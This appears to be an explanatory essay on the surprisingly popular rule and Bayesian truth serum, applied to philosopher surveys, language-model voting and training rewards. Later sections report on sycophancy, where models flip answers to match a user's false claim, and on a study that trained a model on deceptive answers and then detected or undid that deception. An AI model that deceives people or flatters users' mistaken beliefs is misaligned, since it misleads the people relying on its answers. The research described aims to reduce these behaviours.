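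Rationalism is the best case for the rule. The rule's answer differed from the vote on only two questions, choosing rationalism on one and non-physicalism on the other. Most epistemologists who chose a side also favored rationalism, but philosophers of mind favored physicalism more than other philosophers did. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that in a 2020 follow-up survey, 67% of philosophers of mind accepted physicalism, compared with 61% of everyone else.

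The comparison can also depend on who counts as a specialist. In 2009, philosophers of science were more sympathetic than others to the Humean view that laws of nature are just regular patterns. For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers instead treated metaphysicians as the specialists on this question, and 26% of them were sympathetic to the Humean view, compared with 40% of others. The surprisingly popular answer on laws therefore agrees with one group of specialists but not the other.

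Philosophy of religion shows why specialists can't serve as an answer key. In 2020, 78% of its specialists were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. It seems likelier that belief in God draws people to the field than that years of studying the arguments lead them to believe. Bourget and Chalmers accept that philosophers' views may influence their choice of specialism and that their specialism may influence their views. Their data can't show which happened, or whether specialists are more likely to be right.

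The same doubt applies where specialists support the rule. Someone who thinks beauty is a matter of taste may be less likely to specialise in aesthetics, and someone who doubts that numbers exist may find metaphysics less appealing. The aesthetics sample is also small. Of the 38 respondents who named it as a specialism, 37% rejected the choice between "objective" and "subjective", so the 74% in the table comes from at most 24 people.

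An even larger share of epistemologists, 39%, rejected the choice between rationalism and empiricism. These were the two highest rejection rates among the 30 questions. They suggest that two of the rule's most interesting verdicts concern questions whose correct answer may not have been listed.

### Opinion in 2020

If the surprisingly popular answers were insights that had not yet spread through the profession, they might be expected to gain support over time. The 2020 survey repeated the 30 questions, and Bourget and Chalmers compared the results from similar departments. Their comparison covers 24 of the 25 questions on which the rule produced a clear answer, all but the one on politics. Relative to its rivals, the surprisingly popular answer gained support on 12 questions and lost support on the other 12.

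The largest surprise of 2009 was that more philosophers thought aesthetic value objective than subjective. By 2020 the order had reversed, with 38.1% choosing subjective and 37.8% objective before rescaling. Support rose for the analytic-synthetic distinction and moral realism, and fell for classical logic and non-Humeanism about laws.

New hiring could hide individual changes of mind, so this comparison uses only people who answered both surveys. Among them, the surprisingly popular answer gained support on 10 questions and lost it on 14. Most of these changes were small, and a view can be true without becoming more popular. But there is no sign that the 2009 gaps predicted how opinion would change.

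Nobody can repeat the exercise with newer forecasts, because the 2020 survey had no metasurvey. PhilPapers (2020) explained in a planning document that a second one would be less interesting now that the first Survey's results were well known. That makes sense for the old questions, since people who remember the published figures would mostly repeat them, leaving little surprise to measure. But the 2020 survey also asked 70 new questions, on topics such as whether fish are conscious and whether eating meat is permissible. Forecasts for those would have been a fresh test of the rule, because philosophers had no earlier PhilPapers results to remember.

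## Polling language models

Repeating the metasurvey would take hundreds of philosophers, but a language model can answer a question and predict how others will answer in seconds. A researcher could therefore apply the surprisingly popular rule to thousands of questions in an afternoon. So far, the rule has mostly failed to beat a simple vote when models supply the answers.

### Five models, 25 samples each

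Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open models (anyone can download their weights) from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families. They asked each model every question 25 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. In separate prompts, they asked the model what percentage of language models would answer "yes" and how confident it was.

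They then combined the answers in five ways: a majority vote, the most confident answer, a confidence-weighted vote, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. They did this for each model alone and for all five pooled, with 125 votes per question in the pool. No method was reliably better than taking a single sample.

The table averages their single-model results. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would get 50%.

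| Questions | One sample | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 factual questions | 72.0% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| 100 forecasts of events after the models' training | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| 100 commonsense questions (four models) | 63.7% | 46.4% | 49.7% |

With 100 questions, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of roughly seven to ten points, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The commonsense row also looks wrong. GPT-oss-20B's average sample was right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answer was right on only 39% of questions. For both figures to be correct, many of the votes would have to be close, yet the leading answer changed only 1.5% of the time when the researchers varied the amount of randomness.

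Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions, and its makers rejected any that leading models of the time could answer, so it isn't surprising that models do worse than chance on it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.7%, or two questions out of 35, presumably for the pooled models. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. But if the plain vote was right 5.7% of the time, choosing the opposite of the plain vote's answer would have been right 94% of the time, so the 80% mostly reflects how the exam's makers picked the questions.

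An appendix to the paper reports large gains from the rule on these same questions. This and the main text could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If reversing the rule gives 80% accuracy, the rule itself is right about 20% of the time, which is over three times the accuracy of the vote but still much worse than flipping a coin.

On the other three sets, the reversed rule was right about half the time. There are only two answers, so the pooled rule was also right about half the time, which is a worse failure than any in the table. This was true even on the factual questions, where a single sample is right 72% of the time.

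### Asking one model many times

As with Condorcet's voters, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong on any question that the model gets right less than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that, across a set of questions, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of such questions as the number of samples grows.

Given the question, the samples are independent draws from the model's probabilities. But they are not independent given only the correct answer, because they all share the model's errors.

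A bigger problem for the surprisingly popular rule is that repeated samples from one model all draw on the same knowledge. A person who knows one obscure state capital probably knows several. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for a similar pattern across repeated runs of one model and found no sign of it when the samples were independent. A run that gets one capital right is no more likely than another run to get the next one right. The rule therefore has no informed minority to find, because the samples all come from one respondent whose answers vary at random.

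The forecasts in the five-model study couldn't have revealed an informed minority anyway. They came from a separate prompt, so a "no" answer had no forecast paired with it. The prompt also referred to "language models" in general, while all the votes in a single-model poll came from one model.

### Pooling different models

Different models could in principle know different things. The trouble is that they make many of the same mistakes. A common way to measure this is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent voters:

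- Effective voters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between the voters' errors)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 by the same measure. Kohli also tested conditional independence by simulating models that had the same error rates at each level of difficulty but erred independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority and 71.8% for the best single model.

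Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed.

Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Leading models' errors were almost uncorrelated (0.07) with those of small open models. A panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, although its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%).

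*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this is weak evidence of untapped knowledge, because if there were four options per question, 15 random guessers would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

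Models can agree even when no answer is correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. Some pairs agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. If all four letters were equally popular, a pair with that kappa would agree 51% of the time instead of 25%. Kappa already corrects for both models choosing the same letter more often than the others, so these models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways. Perhaps both tended to pick a letter that appeared in the string.

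### Shared errors don't always defeat the rule

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule based only on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably find the truth. This conclusion is too strong, because the surprisingly popular rule is meant for cases where most people make the same mistake.

If the ideal respondents from the Philadelphia example were asked about many cities, half of which are capitals, they would be right 90% of the time when the city is a capital and 40% of the time when it isn't. Their errors would have an overall correlation of 0.27, so even a million of them would be equivalent to fewer than four independent voters. A majority vote would get half the questions wrong, but the surprisingly popular rule would get every question right because the forecasts show how many "yes" votes to expect from the city's fame alone.

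So we can't tell from a high error correlation whether the rule will fail. The models' forecasts of the vote matter more. In the five-model study, these were close to the actual vote, but the models' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, which is a more damaging result than the correlated errors.

The surprisingly popular rule works by finding a particular kind of error in people's forecasts of the vote. The Philadelphia respondents underestimated the "no" vote, forecasting 27% on average when it was 40%, because most of them lacked the evidence against Philadelphia. If everyone forecasts the vote correctly, an answer can beat its forecast only by luck. That would explain why the pooled rule performed at chance on factual questions.

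The conference version of the study, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests using agreement among models more modestly, as a warning that a question needs checking against outside evidence.

### Code review

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items and used several versions of the truth serum score to choose the answers. All the versions, as well as the surprisingly popular rule, were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

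The differences were statistically significant, but they involve very few items. The p-value for the surprisingly popular rule is 0.0078, which is what the usual exact test gives if exactly one of the two methods was right on only eight items, and the majority vote was the right one each time. Eight of 871 items is 0.9%, which matches the reported gap. The rule almost always agreed with the vote, and apparently was never right when the vote was wrong.

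The truth serum did better on calibration, which is how closely a method's confidence matches its accuracy. Answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Every version of the serum had a calibration error 21% to 32% lower than the majority vote's. When four similar models agree, the vote looks unanimous and is therefore overconfident. Liu thinks the serum helps by shrinking such extreme values. If so, a simpler correction, lowering the confidence of every unanimous vote, might work just as well.

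Liu blames the loss of accuracy on three things: the models share training data, they don't act strategically, and their stated confidence isn't a coherent belief. The lack of strategic behavior shouldn't matter for choosing an answer, since nobody in the original experiments on the surprisingly popular rule received truth serum payments either. The size of the panel probably matters more, because the theorem assumes a very large group and four voters can only produce shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

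### Reversing the forecasts

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, dispense with asking for forecasts. They calculate them from how often models have agreed in the past:

1. Every model answers a large set of questions, with the options in random order.
2. For each pair of models, the analyst counts how often they gave each combination of answers. This shows, for example, how likely model A is to choose the first option when model B does.
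3. On each question, the analyst treats these frequencies as the models' forecasts of one another and applies the surprisingly popular rule as usual.
4. The inverse rule makes the same comparison, but uses the forecasts that each model would have made if it had given a different answer.

With two possible answers, both rules reduce to a weighted vote. The surprisingly popular rule weights each model by how often it disagrees with the other models, and the inverse rule weights it by how often it agrees with them.

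In an example from Ai and colleagues, two models are always right and two flip coins. Each perfect model agrees with the other perfect model every time and with each coin-flipper half the time, which averages two thirds. The coin-flippers agree with everyone half the time. On a quarter of the questions, both coin-flippers are wrong and the vote is tied:

| Rule | Weight for the right answer | Weight for the wrong answer |
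|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | 2 |
| Surprisingly popular | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |
| Inverse | 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

Over all questions, the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time, the majority 87.5% (breaking ties at random) and the inverse rule 100%.

Ai and colleagues prove that this ordering holds generally in their setting, but the theorem is about the average margin by which votes for the correct answer exceed the rule's baseline. A rule can do better on that measure without being right more often.

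The proof also assumes away the problem that the surprisingly popular rule was meant to solve. In the basic version, models err independently and are at least as accurate as guessing. An extension lets questions vary in difficulty, but every model is still at least as accurate as guessing on every question. No question misleads most models the way the Philadelphia question misleads most people, so the majority is wrong only by chance. Models that often disagree with the rest are then less accurate, and the surprisingly popular rule gives them the most weight.

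The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Phi-4, in panels of four. These are the results for the strongest panel:

| Task | Majority | Surprisingly popular | Inverse | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two responses | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| Answer exam questions with four options | 89.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Predict whether a mother will listen to a health message | 85.2% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

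Across 16 panels and three tasks, the inverse rule beat the majority in 46 of 48 cases. The gains averaged between one and three points, depending on the task. The surprisingly popular rule never beat the majority on the exam questions and did so in only four panels on the health messages. But on the response comparisons it beat the majority in 15 of 16 panels, by an average of 1.5 points, and the theory doesn't predict this result.

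In theory, the two rules should give opposite answers whenever four models split two against two, so one should gain on a random tie-break about as much as the other loses. This happened in a simulation, where the inverse rule scored 90.5%, the majority 85.1% and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%. On real comparisons of responses, both rules usually beat the majority, probably because some models favour one position on the list. GPT-3.5, for example, chose the first option 76% of the time on the health messages. The agreement counts reflect such habits, so both rules can discount them, much as the original rule discounted people's readiness to call a big city the capital.

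Neither rule helps much when models make the same mistake. On 13,886 exam questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, the majority was right 17.2% of the time and the inverse rule 18.7%. A related method, which estimates each model's accuracy from the agreement counts, was right 24.8% of the time.

### A fairer test

None of these experiments fully met the requirements of the surprisingly popular rule. Samples from one model have no private evidence. In the five-model study, a model's forecast wasn't tied to the answer it had just given. Liu's panel was tiny. The forecasts used by Ai and colleagues depend only on which models gave which answers, so a model that recognises a trick question has no way to forecast that the others will answer it wrongly.

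A better experiment would have each model answer a question and then, in the same conversation, forecast the answers of a named panel. The panel should be large, and it should mix strong and weak models, since a strong model may know both the answer and why a weaker one will get it wrong. The questions shouldn't come from a set chosen because models fail on it.

Hossain and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in one panel, but the four voting rules they compared don't use forecasts. Their results suggest that a panel of only the latest models would be a poor choice, because those models share many of their errors.

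### Surprisingly likely answers

An earlier approach did without a panel altogether. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, treated a model's training data as the crowd, with each relevant passage counting as one person's answer. The score borrows the idea behind the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on a rarer answer:

- Score = probability of the response after the question ÷ probability of the response after a bare question mark

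The Bible doesn't say which fruit Adam and Eve ate. Suppose a model is asked which it was, and gives "an apple" a probability of 6% after the question and 2% after a bare question mark (these figures are invented). "An apple" then scores 3, the ratio of the two probabilities. If "the Bible doesn't say" has probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, it scores 10 and wins, although it is the less likely response to the question.

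Goel tested this on GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2 (2023), using versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which people often have false beliefs, accuracy rose from 36% to 52% for the largest GPT-2 and from 34% to 58% for the smallest LLaMA-2.

TruthfulQA's makers expected models to get its questions wrong, so Goel warned that a method could score well on it merely by flipping a model's answers. The method did more than flip answers for the smallest LLaMA-2, where it corrected 313 wrong answers and kept 161 right ones, but changed 120 right ones to wrong ones. It also raised the same model's score from 77% to 82% on a story-completion test that wasn't built around mistakes. But it did badly where the right response was bland. On questions about misinformation, many of which had "I have no comment" as the correct answer, the model's accuracy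 fell from 75% to 8%.

Newer models still favor popular options. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds this bias in 22 models and notes that the correct option is often less popular than the wrong ones. Other researchers have since moved from selecting a model's answers to training the model. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models, and Mytsyk and colleagues use the truth serum score as a training reward.

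## Truth serum scores as a training reward

Choosing among a model's answers doesn't change the model. To change it, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes those that scored above average more likely. In mathematics or programming, the program can usually check each answer against a known solution. But training needs only a number for each answer, so a score calculated from the answers themselves will also work.

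### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest such score uses a vote. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, treats the most common answer among a model's own samples as correct and rewards every sample that matches it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a 7-billion-parameter model whose majority answer was right on 66.4% of a set of maths problems before this training and 85.2% afterwards.

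*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the vote can go wrong. The samples may happen to favour an answer the model doesn't usually give, or the model's usual answer may be wrong. Taking more samples fixes the first problem but, as with Condorcet's voters, makes the usual answer more likely to win even when it's wrong.

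### The truth serum as a reward

Mytsyk and colleagues replaced the vote with the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. They had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a misleading remark from a user, and then checked them. In one, the user mentions living in La Paz and having heard that it is the capital of Bolivia, then asks whether the capital is Sucre (it is).

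They trained SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 of the questions:

1. The model responds 64 times to the same question and remark. Each response contains some reasoning, an answer, and a forecast of the percentage of people who would answer "true".
2. A program treats the 64 responses as the crowd and gives each one its truth serum score, with the information and prediction scores weighted equally.
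3. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The scores sum to zero, so zero is also the group's average. (Responses that the program can't read get a fixed penalty.)

On 100 test questions, the remark changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the remark present rose from 80% to 93%. Without the remark, accuracy was 97% before training and 95% after, so training mostly helped the model keep correct answers it could already give. These figures come from a single training run.

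The theory behind the method treats each response as a respondent with a private impression. Without pressure from a user, the model has some probability of answering "true", and an honest response is one random draw from that probability. A sycophantic response gives the user's answer regardless of the draw. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest responses have the higher expected score in a large group whose forecasts accurately predict the group's answers, even if many of the other responses are sycophantic, but they don't prove that training on the score will reduce sycophancy.

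In this version of the theorem, the "true state" is the model's own tendency to answer "true", not any fact about Bolivia. Mytsyk and colleagues accept that if the model's belief were wrong, the same reward would preserve the error.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In one example, 90% of the model's honest responses agree with the user, but each response forecasts about 50% agreement. Always giving the user's answer earns an information score of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for honesty. This is fairly harmless, because the model mostly agrees with the user anyway.

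### Two different crowds

The prompt asks the model to forecast what percentage of "people on Earth" will answer "true", but the score compares this forecast with the model's own 64 responses. Prelec's respondents forecast the answers of the same population that was used to score them. Mytsyk and colleagues say that a language model has no natural population of peers, so they use people as a stand-in. They didn't check how well this substitution works.

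One of their training groups shows the danger. The question was whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and a user had claimed that the capital is Erdenet. In three of the responses, the model reasoned correctly that it is Ulaanbaatar, but answered "false" and predicted that 95%, 50% and 95% of people would answer "true".

Suppose 63 responses had behaved like this and one had answered "true", with every response forecasting 90% "true". The forecast might be reasonable for people, but it is hopeless for this group:

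| | "False" (63 responses) | "True" (1 response) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Forecast share | 10% | 90% |
| Information score | +2.29 | −4.05 |
| Total score | +0.10 | −6.24 |

The truth serum score heavily penalises the only response that gave the correct answer, because the sycophantic answer is far more common than the forecasts implied. Mytsyk and colleagues expected this early in training, before the forecasts had adjusted to the group. Flips rose at first in four of the five runs that used truth serum scores, though this could be noise, since each version was run only once.

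The forecasts will adjust only if the model learns to predict its own answers when asked to predict people's. Until then, the score rewards answers that the model gives more often than it predicts people will. Sometimes this helps. If 90% of a model's responses reject a popular myth and every response forecasts that only 40% of people will, rejecting the myth earns +0.81 and accepting it earns −1.79. But if most responses give a false answer and forecast that most people will give the correct one, the false answer earns a bonus in the same way.

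Researchers could specify the right crowd in the prompt by asking the model what percentage of its other attempts will answer "true". This experiment seems easy to run.

### Which part of the score matters

Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training with different combinations of the two scores, and once with correct answers as the reward. These are the results under an ordinary prompt that doesn't ask for a forecast. Before training, the flip rate was 23% and accuracy under pressure was 78% to 80%.

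| Reward | Answers flipped by the remark | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores equally | 4% | 93% |
| Information score only | 47% | 49% |
| Prediction score only | 9% | 89% |
| Both, prediction score doubled | 2% | 94% |
| Both, information score doubled | 9% | 90% |
| Correct answers | 5% | 95% |

The information score fails on its own because nothing keeps the forecasts accurate. Suppose 60% of responses answer "true" while every forecast stays at 50%. "True" then earns +0.18 and "false" earns −0.22, so training makes "true" more common, which widens the gap in the next round, until every response is "true". The actual run ended much like this. When the prompt asked for a forecast, the trained model gave the same answer regardless of the remark and was right about half the time. Its flip rate was therefore zero, so a low flip rate alone doesn't show that a model has become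 honest.

It is harder to explain why the prediction score works alone, since it depends only on the forecast. When the prompt asked for a forecast, the prediction score alone reduced flips by 21 points, compared with 19 for the full score. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. The prompt included a sentence saying that answers more common than expected would be rewarded, which may have changed the model's behaviour. Alternatively, responses with the majority answer may also have contained better forecasts, so rewarding good forecasts indirectly rewarded the majority answer.

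If the second explanation is right, a plain majority vote might work just as well. The untrained model already answered correctly about 80% of the time under pressure, so the honest answer was probably the majority answer in most groups. Mytsyk and colleagues didn't try a majority-vote reward, which is the comparison I would most like to see.

They tried other peer prediction rules. The Peer Truth Serum, which gives a larger reward for matching on a rarer answer, cut flips by 15 points under the ordinary prompt. Its table of how common each answer is came from the model's own earlier responses to the question. Flips rose by 11 points with the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum and barely changed with a variant that fixes the group's total reward.

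This is the reverse of what the theorems would suggest, because the robust rule makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of three or more, while the Peer Truth Serum has the weakest guarantee of the three. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that giving larger rewards for rarer answers reduces sycophancy. They also mention that noise could explain the result, since the robust rule scores each response against only two others, while the original truth serum uses all 64. The prediction score's success when used alone also counts against the conjecture, because that score gives no extra reward for a rare answer.

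### Other models and the cost

The method worked much less well on other models:

| Model | Change in flips, ordinary prompt | Change in flips, prompt with forecast | Extra rounds before giving way (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19 points | −19 points | +0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | −9 points | −12 points | +1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1 point | −9 points | +0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2 points | −3 points | +0.18 |
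| Gemma-3-4B | +3 points | −1 point | +0.62 |

The last column comes from a second test, with separate training, in which a user pushes back over five rounds. All five models kept their answers longer, and the improvement was statistically significant for SmolLM3, Phi-3 and Gemma. On the true-or-false questions, the changes for Llama, Qwen and Gemma were not significant. Qwen had little room to improve, since the remark changed only 10% of its answers before training.

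The Phi-3 result depended partly on the correct answers. The automatic procedure for choosing the final version of the model picked one that had collapsed onto a single answer, so Mytsyk and colleagues chose an earlier version by hand after using the correct answers to check its accuracy.

The training also takes a lot of computation. A rival method, which teaches the model from examples that pair correct answers with unrelated user opinions, cut flips to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation. The real gap is larger, because that count leaves out the work of generating the 64 responses. When someone has the correct answers, the rival method is the better choice. The truth serum reward is meant for questions where nobody has them, but all the true-or-false questions in these experiments had known answers.

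### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen dispense with the forecasts in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their score involves three roles:

- The source is the model whose answer is being scored.
- The target is another model that has answered the same question.
- The expert is a third model, often much weaker, that estimates how likely the target's answer is.

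The expert makes this estimate twice, with and without seeing the source's answer:

- Source's score = ln(probability of the target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln(probability of the target's answer without it)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the source earns ln 3, or 1.10. If the answer misleads the expert and the probability drops to 5%, the source loses 0.69. The models take turns as source and target, and a model's total is the sum of its scores over every target and expert. Qiu and colleagues call this mutual predictability. It works on long written answers because a language model can assign a probability to any text. To show the expert what to expect, Qiu and colleagues first give it three other questions with both models' answers.

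The Philadelphia example shows why honesty can earn a higher score. An ideal expert puts the probability that the target answers "yes" at 75% before seeing the source's answer, 78% after a "yes" and 66% after a "no". A source with the impression "no" has an expected score of +0.020 if it answers honestly and −0.018 if it lies. A source with the impression "yes" has an expected score of +0.002 if it answers honestly and −0.032 if it lies. Because Philadelphia isn't the capital, only 60% of targets answer "yes", so a "no" scores +0.046 on average and a "yes" scores −0.028. The correct minority answer scores higher, as it does under the truth serum.

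But this depends on the expert being able to predict how people answer such questions. Suppose the expert has learned only that models tend to agree, so its prediction starts at 50% and rises to 70% for whichever answer the source gave. Against the same targets, a "yes" now scores about zero and a "no" scores −0.17, so the score rewards agreement.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone shares a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. They also prove an approximate version for participants with different priors, if there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population.

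### Undoing deception

To test the score as a reward, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it helped train.

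This training restored most of the accuracy that the model had lost. It worked better than asking the tiny expert to grade the answers directly or using a 7-billion-parameter model as the grader. It had little effect on models that nobody had trained to deceive, and there is little sign that it taught models anything new.

Qiu and colleagues also used the score to tell honest answers from deceptive ones, without any training. Models that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Mutual predictability tended to work better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Their explanation is that a weak expert relies on the source, while a strong one can mostly work out the answer for itself. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to a weak expert's predictions and gets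 a lower score.

The pattern is uneven, though. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive copy on 79% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert from the Qwen family, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%, which is below chance.

### Shared information is not always true

Deception is easier to detect than mistakes. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between individual answers' scores and whether the answers were correct. It was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with a 3-billion one and −0.16 with a 7-billion one. They note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, which reasonably explains the 0.19 but can't explain the negative values. When the 7-billion-parameter model graded answers directly, the correlation was 0.24.

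The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. So the score was almost no help in identifying the right answers in the humanities, the closest of these categories to philosophy.

The score rewards information that the source and target share, even if it is false. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. Models can also share a writing style, so Qiu and colleagues tested participants from different model families to check that style wasn't driving the results.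 The advantage of weak experts remained.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula differently, to set the size of training updates. Three small models answer a maths question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer counts as the group's. Each earlier response is scored by how much it raised its own model's probability of giving that final answer. A higher score leads to a smaller update, on the theory that a model already in line with the group has less to learn. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the set of problems.

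It isn't clear why this works. In the published formula, each of the earlier models trains on its own response, so a bigger update makes that response more likely. The responses that fit the group's answer worst therefore get the strongest reinforcement, which looks like the opposite of what Feng and colleagues intended. The last model trains on the group's answer, and the models take turns being last, so the gains may come from that step.

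### When errors cancel

Majority-vote training improves accuracy a lot, which is puzzling if these rewards only reinforce the answers a model already gives. Wilson and colleagues have a good explanation. A training step combines the updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the mistakes on different questions push the model in the same direction.

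In their maths experiments, the updates from wrong majority answers pointed in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while those from correct answers reinforced one another. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority answer was wrong on 76, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those.

They also deliberately reversed some of the right-or-wrong marks in the answer key. Reversing up to 30% at random made the average update smaller but didn't change its direction. At 30%, the update shrinks to 40% of its original size, because each reversed mark cancels a correct one. When they reversed the same fraction by a consistent rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. Larger batches can't fix errors of this kind. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training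 to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions.

Philosophical errors seem likely to be shared across questions. Algebra mistakes on different problems are mostly unrelated, but a model that had absorbed too much of one school's outlook would probably lean the same way on free will, consciousness and the existence of numbers. Nobody has run this analysis on truth serum rewards. If the school's answers were also surprisingly common among the model's own responses, these rewards would have the same problem, and training on more philosophical questions would strengthen the bias.

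## Training an AI to predict expert opinion

When a model's own responses serve as the crowd, training can only reinforce what the model already tends to say. A panel of human experts might know things the model doesn't. A developer could reward the AI for predicting what the experts will say (consensus forecasting) or for giving an answer that is more common among the experts than they predicted (surprise-based scoring).

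### Four tasks and what they reward

Suppose a large panel behaves like the ideal Philadelphia respondents. If Philadelphia is the capital, 90% answer "yes", and if it isn't, 60% do. Experts who answer "yes" forecast a 78% "yes" share, and the others forecast 66%. The AI isn't on the panel, but it knows these figures and has its own probability that Philadelphia is the capital. The developer could set it any of these tasks:

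- Majority task: the AI names the answer that most experts give, and earns a point if it is right.
- Share task: the AI forecasts the percentage of experts who answer "yes", and loses the square of its error.
- Gap task: the AI forecasts that percentage and also the experts' average forecast of it, and loses the square of each error. The developer compares the two numbers to get the surprisingly popular answer.
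- Truth serum task: the AI answers "yes" or "no" and earns that answer's information score among the experts.

An AI that maximises its expected reward would respond like this:

| The AI's probability that Philadelphia is the capital | 90% | 45% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority task | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Share task | 87% | 73.5% | 63% |
| Gap task | 87% against 76.4%, so "yes" | 73.5% against 74.8%, so "no" | 63% against 73.6%, so "no" |
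| Truth serum task | "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" |

In the majority task, the answer is always "yes", because most experts say "yes" in either case. An AI that knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania therefore gets the same reward as one that knows nothing about the state.

The share task is also consensus forecasting, but it already rewards knowing the truth. An AI that knows the capital makes no error, while one that thinks both possibilities equally likely forecasts 75% and is 15 points off either way. The best forecast is 60% plus 30% times the AI's probability that the answer is "yes". Anyone who knows the 60% and the 90% can therefore work backwards from a forecast of 63% to a probability of 10%. For a real question, nobody knows those two percentages, so the developer sees only a forecast that 63% of experts will say "yes", which looks like support for the wrong answer.

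The gap task avoids this problem. The experts' average forecast will be 76.8% if Philadelphia is the capital and 73.2% if it isn't, so the AI's two forecasts cross when it thinks there is a 50% chance that Philadelphia is the capital. The developer can therefore tell which answer the AI thinks is more likely without knowing the 60% or the 90%.

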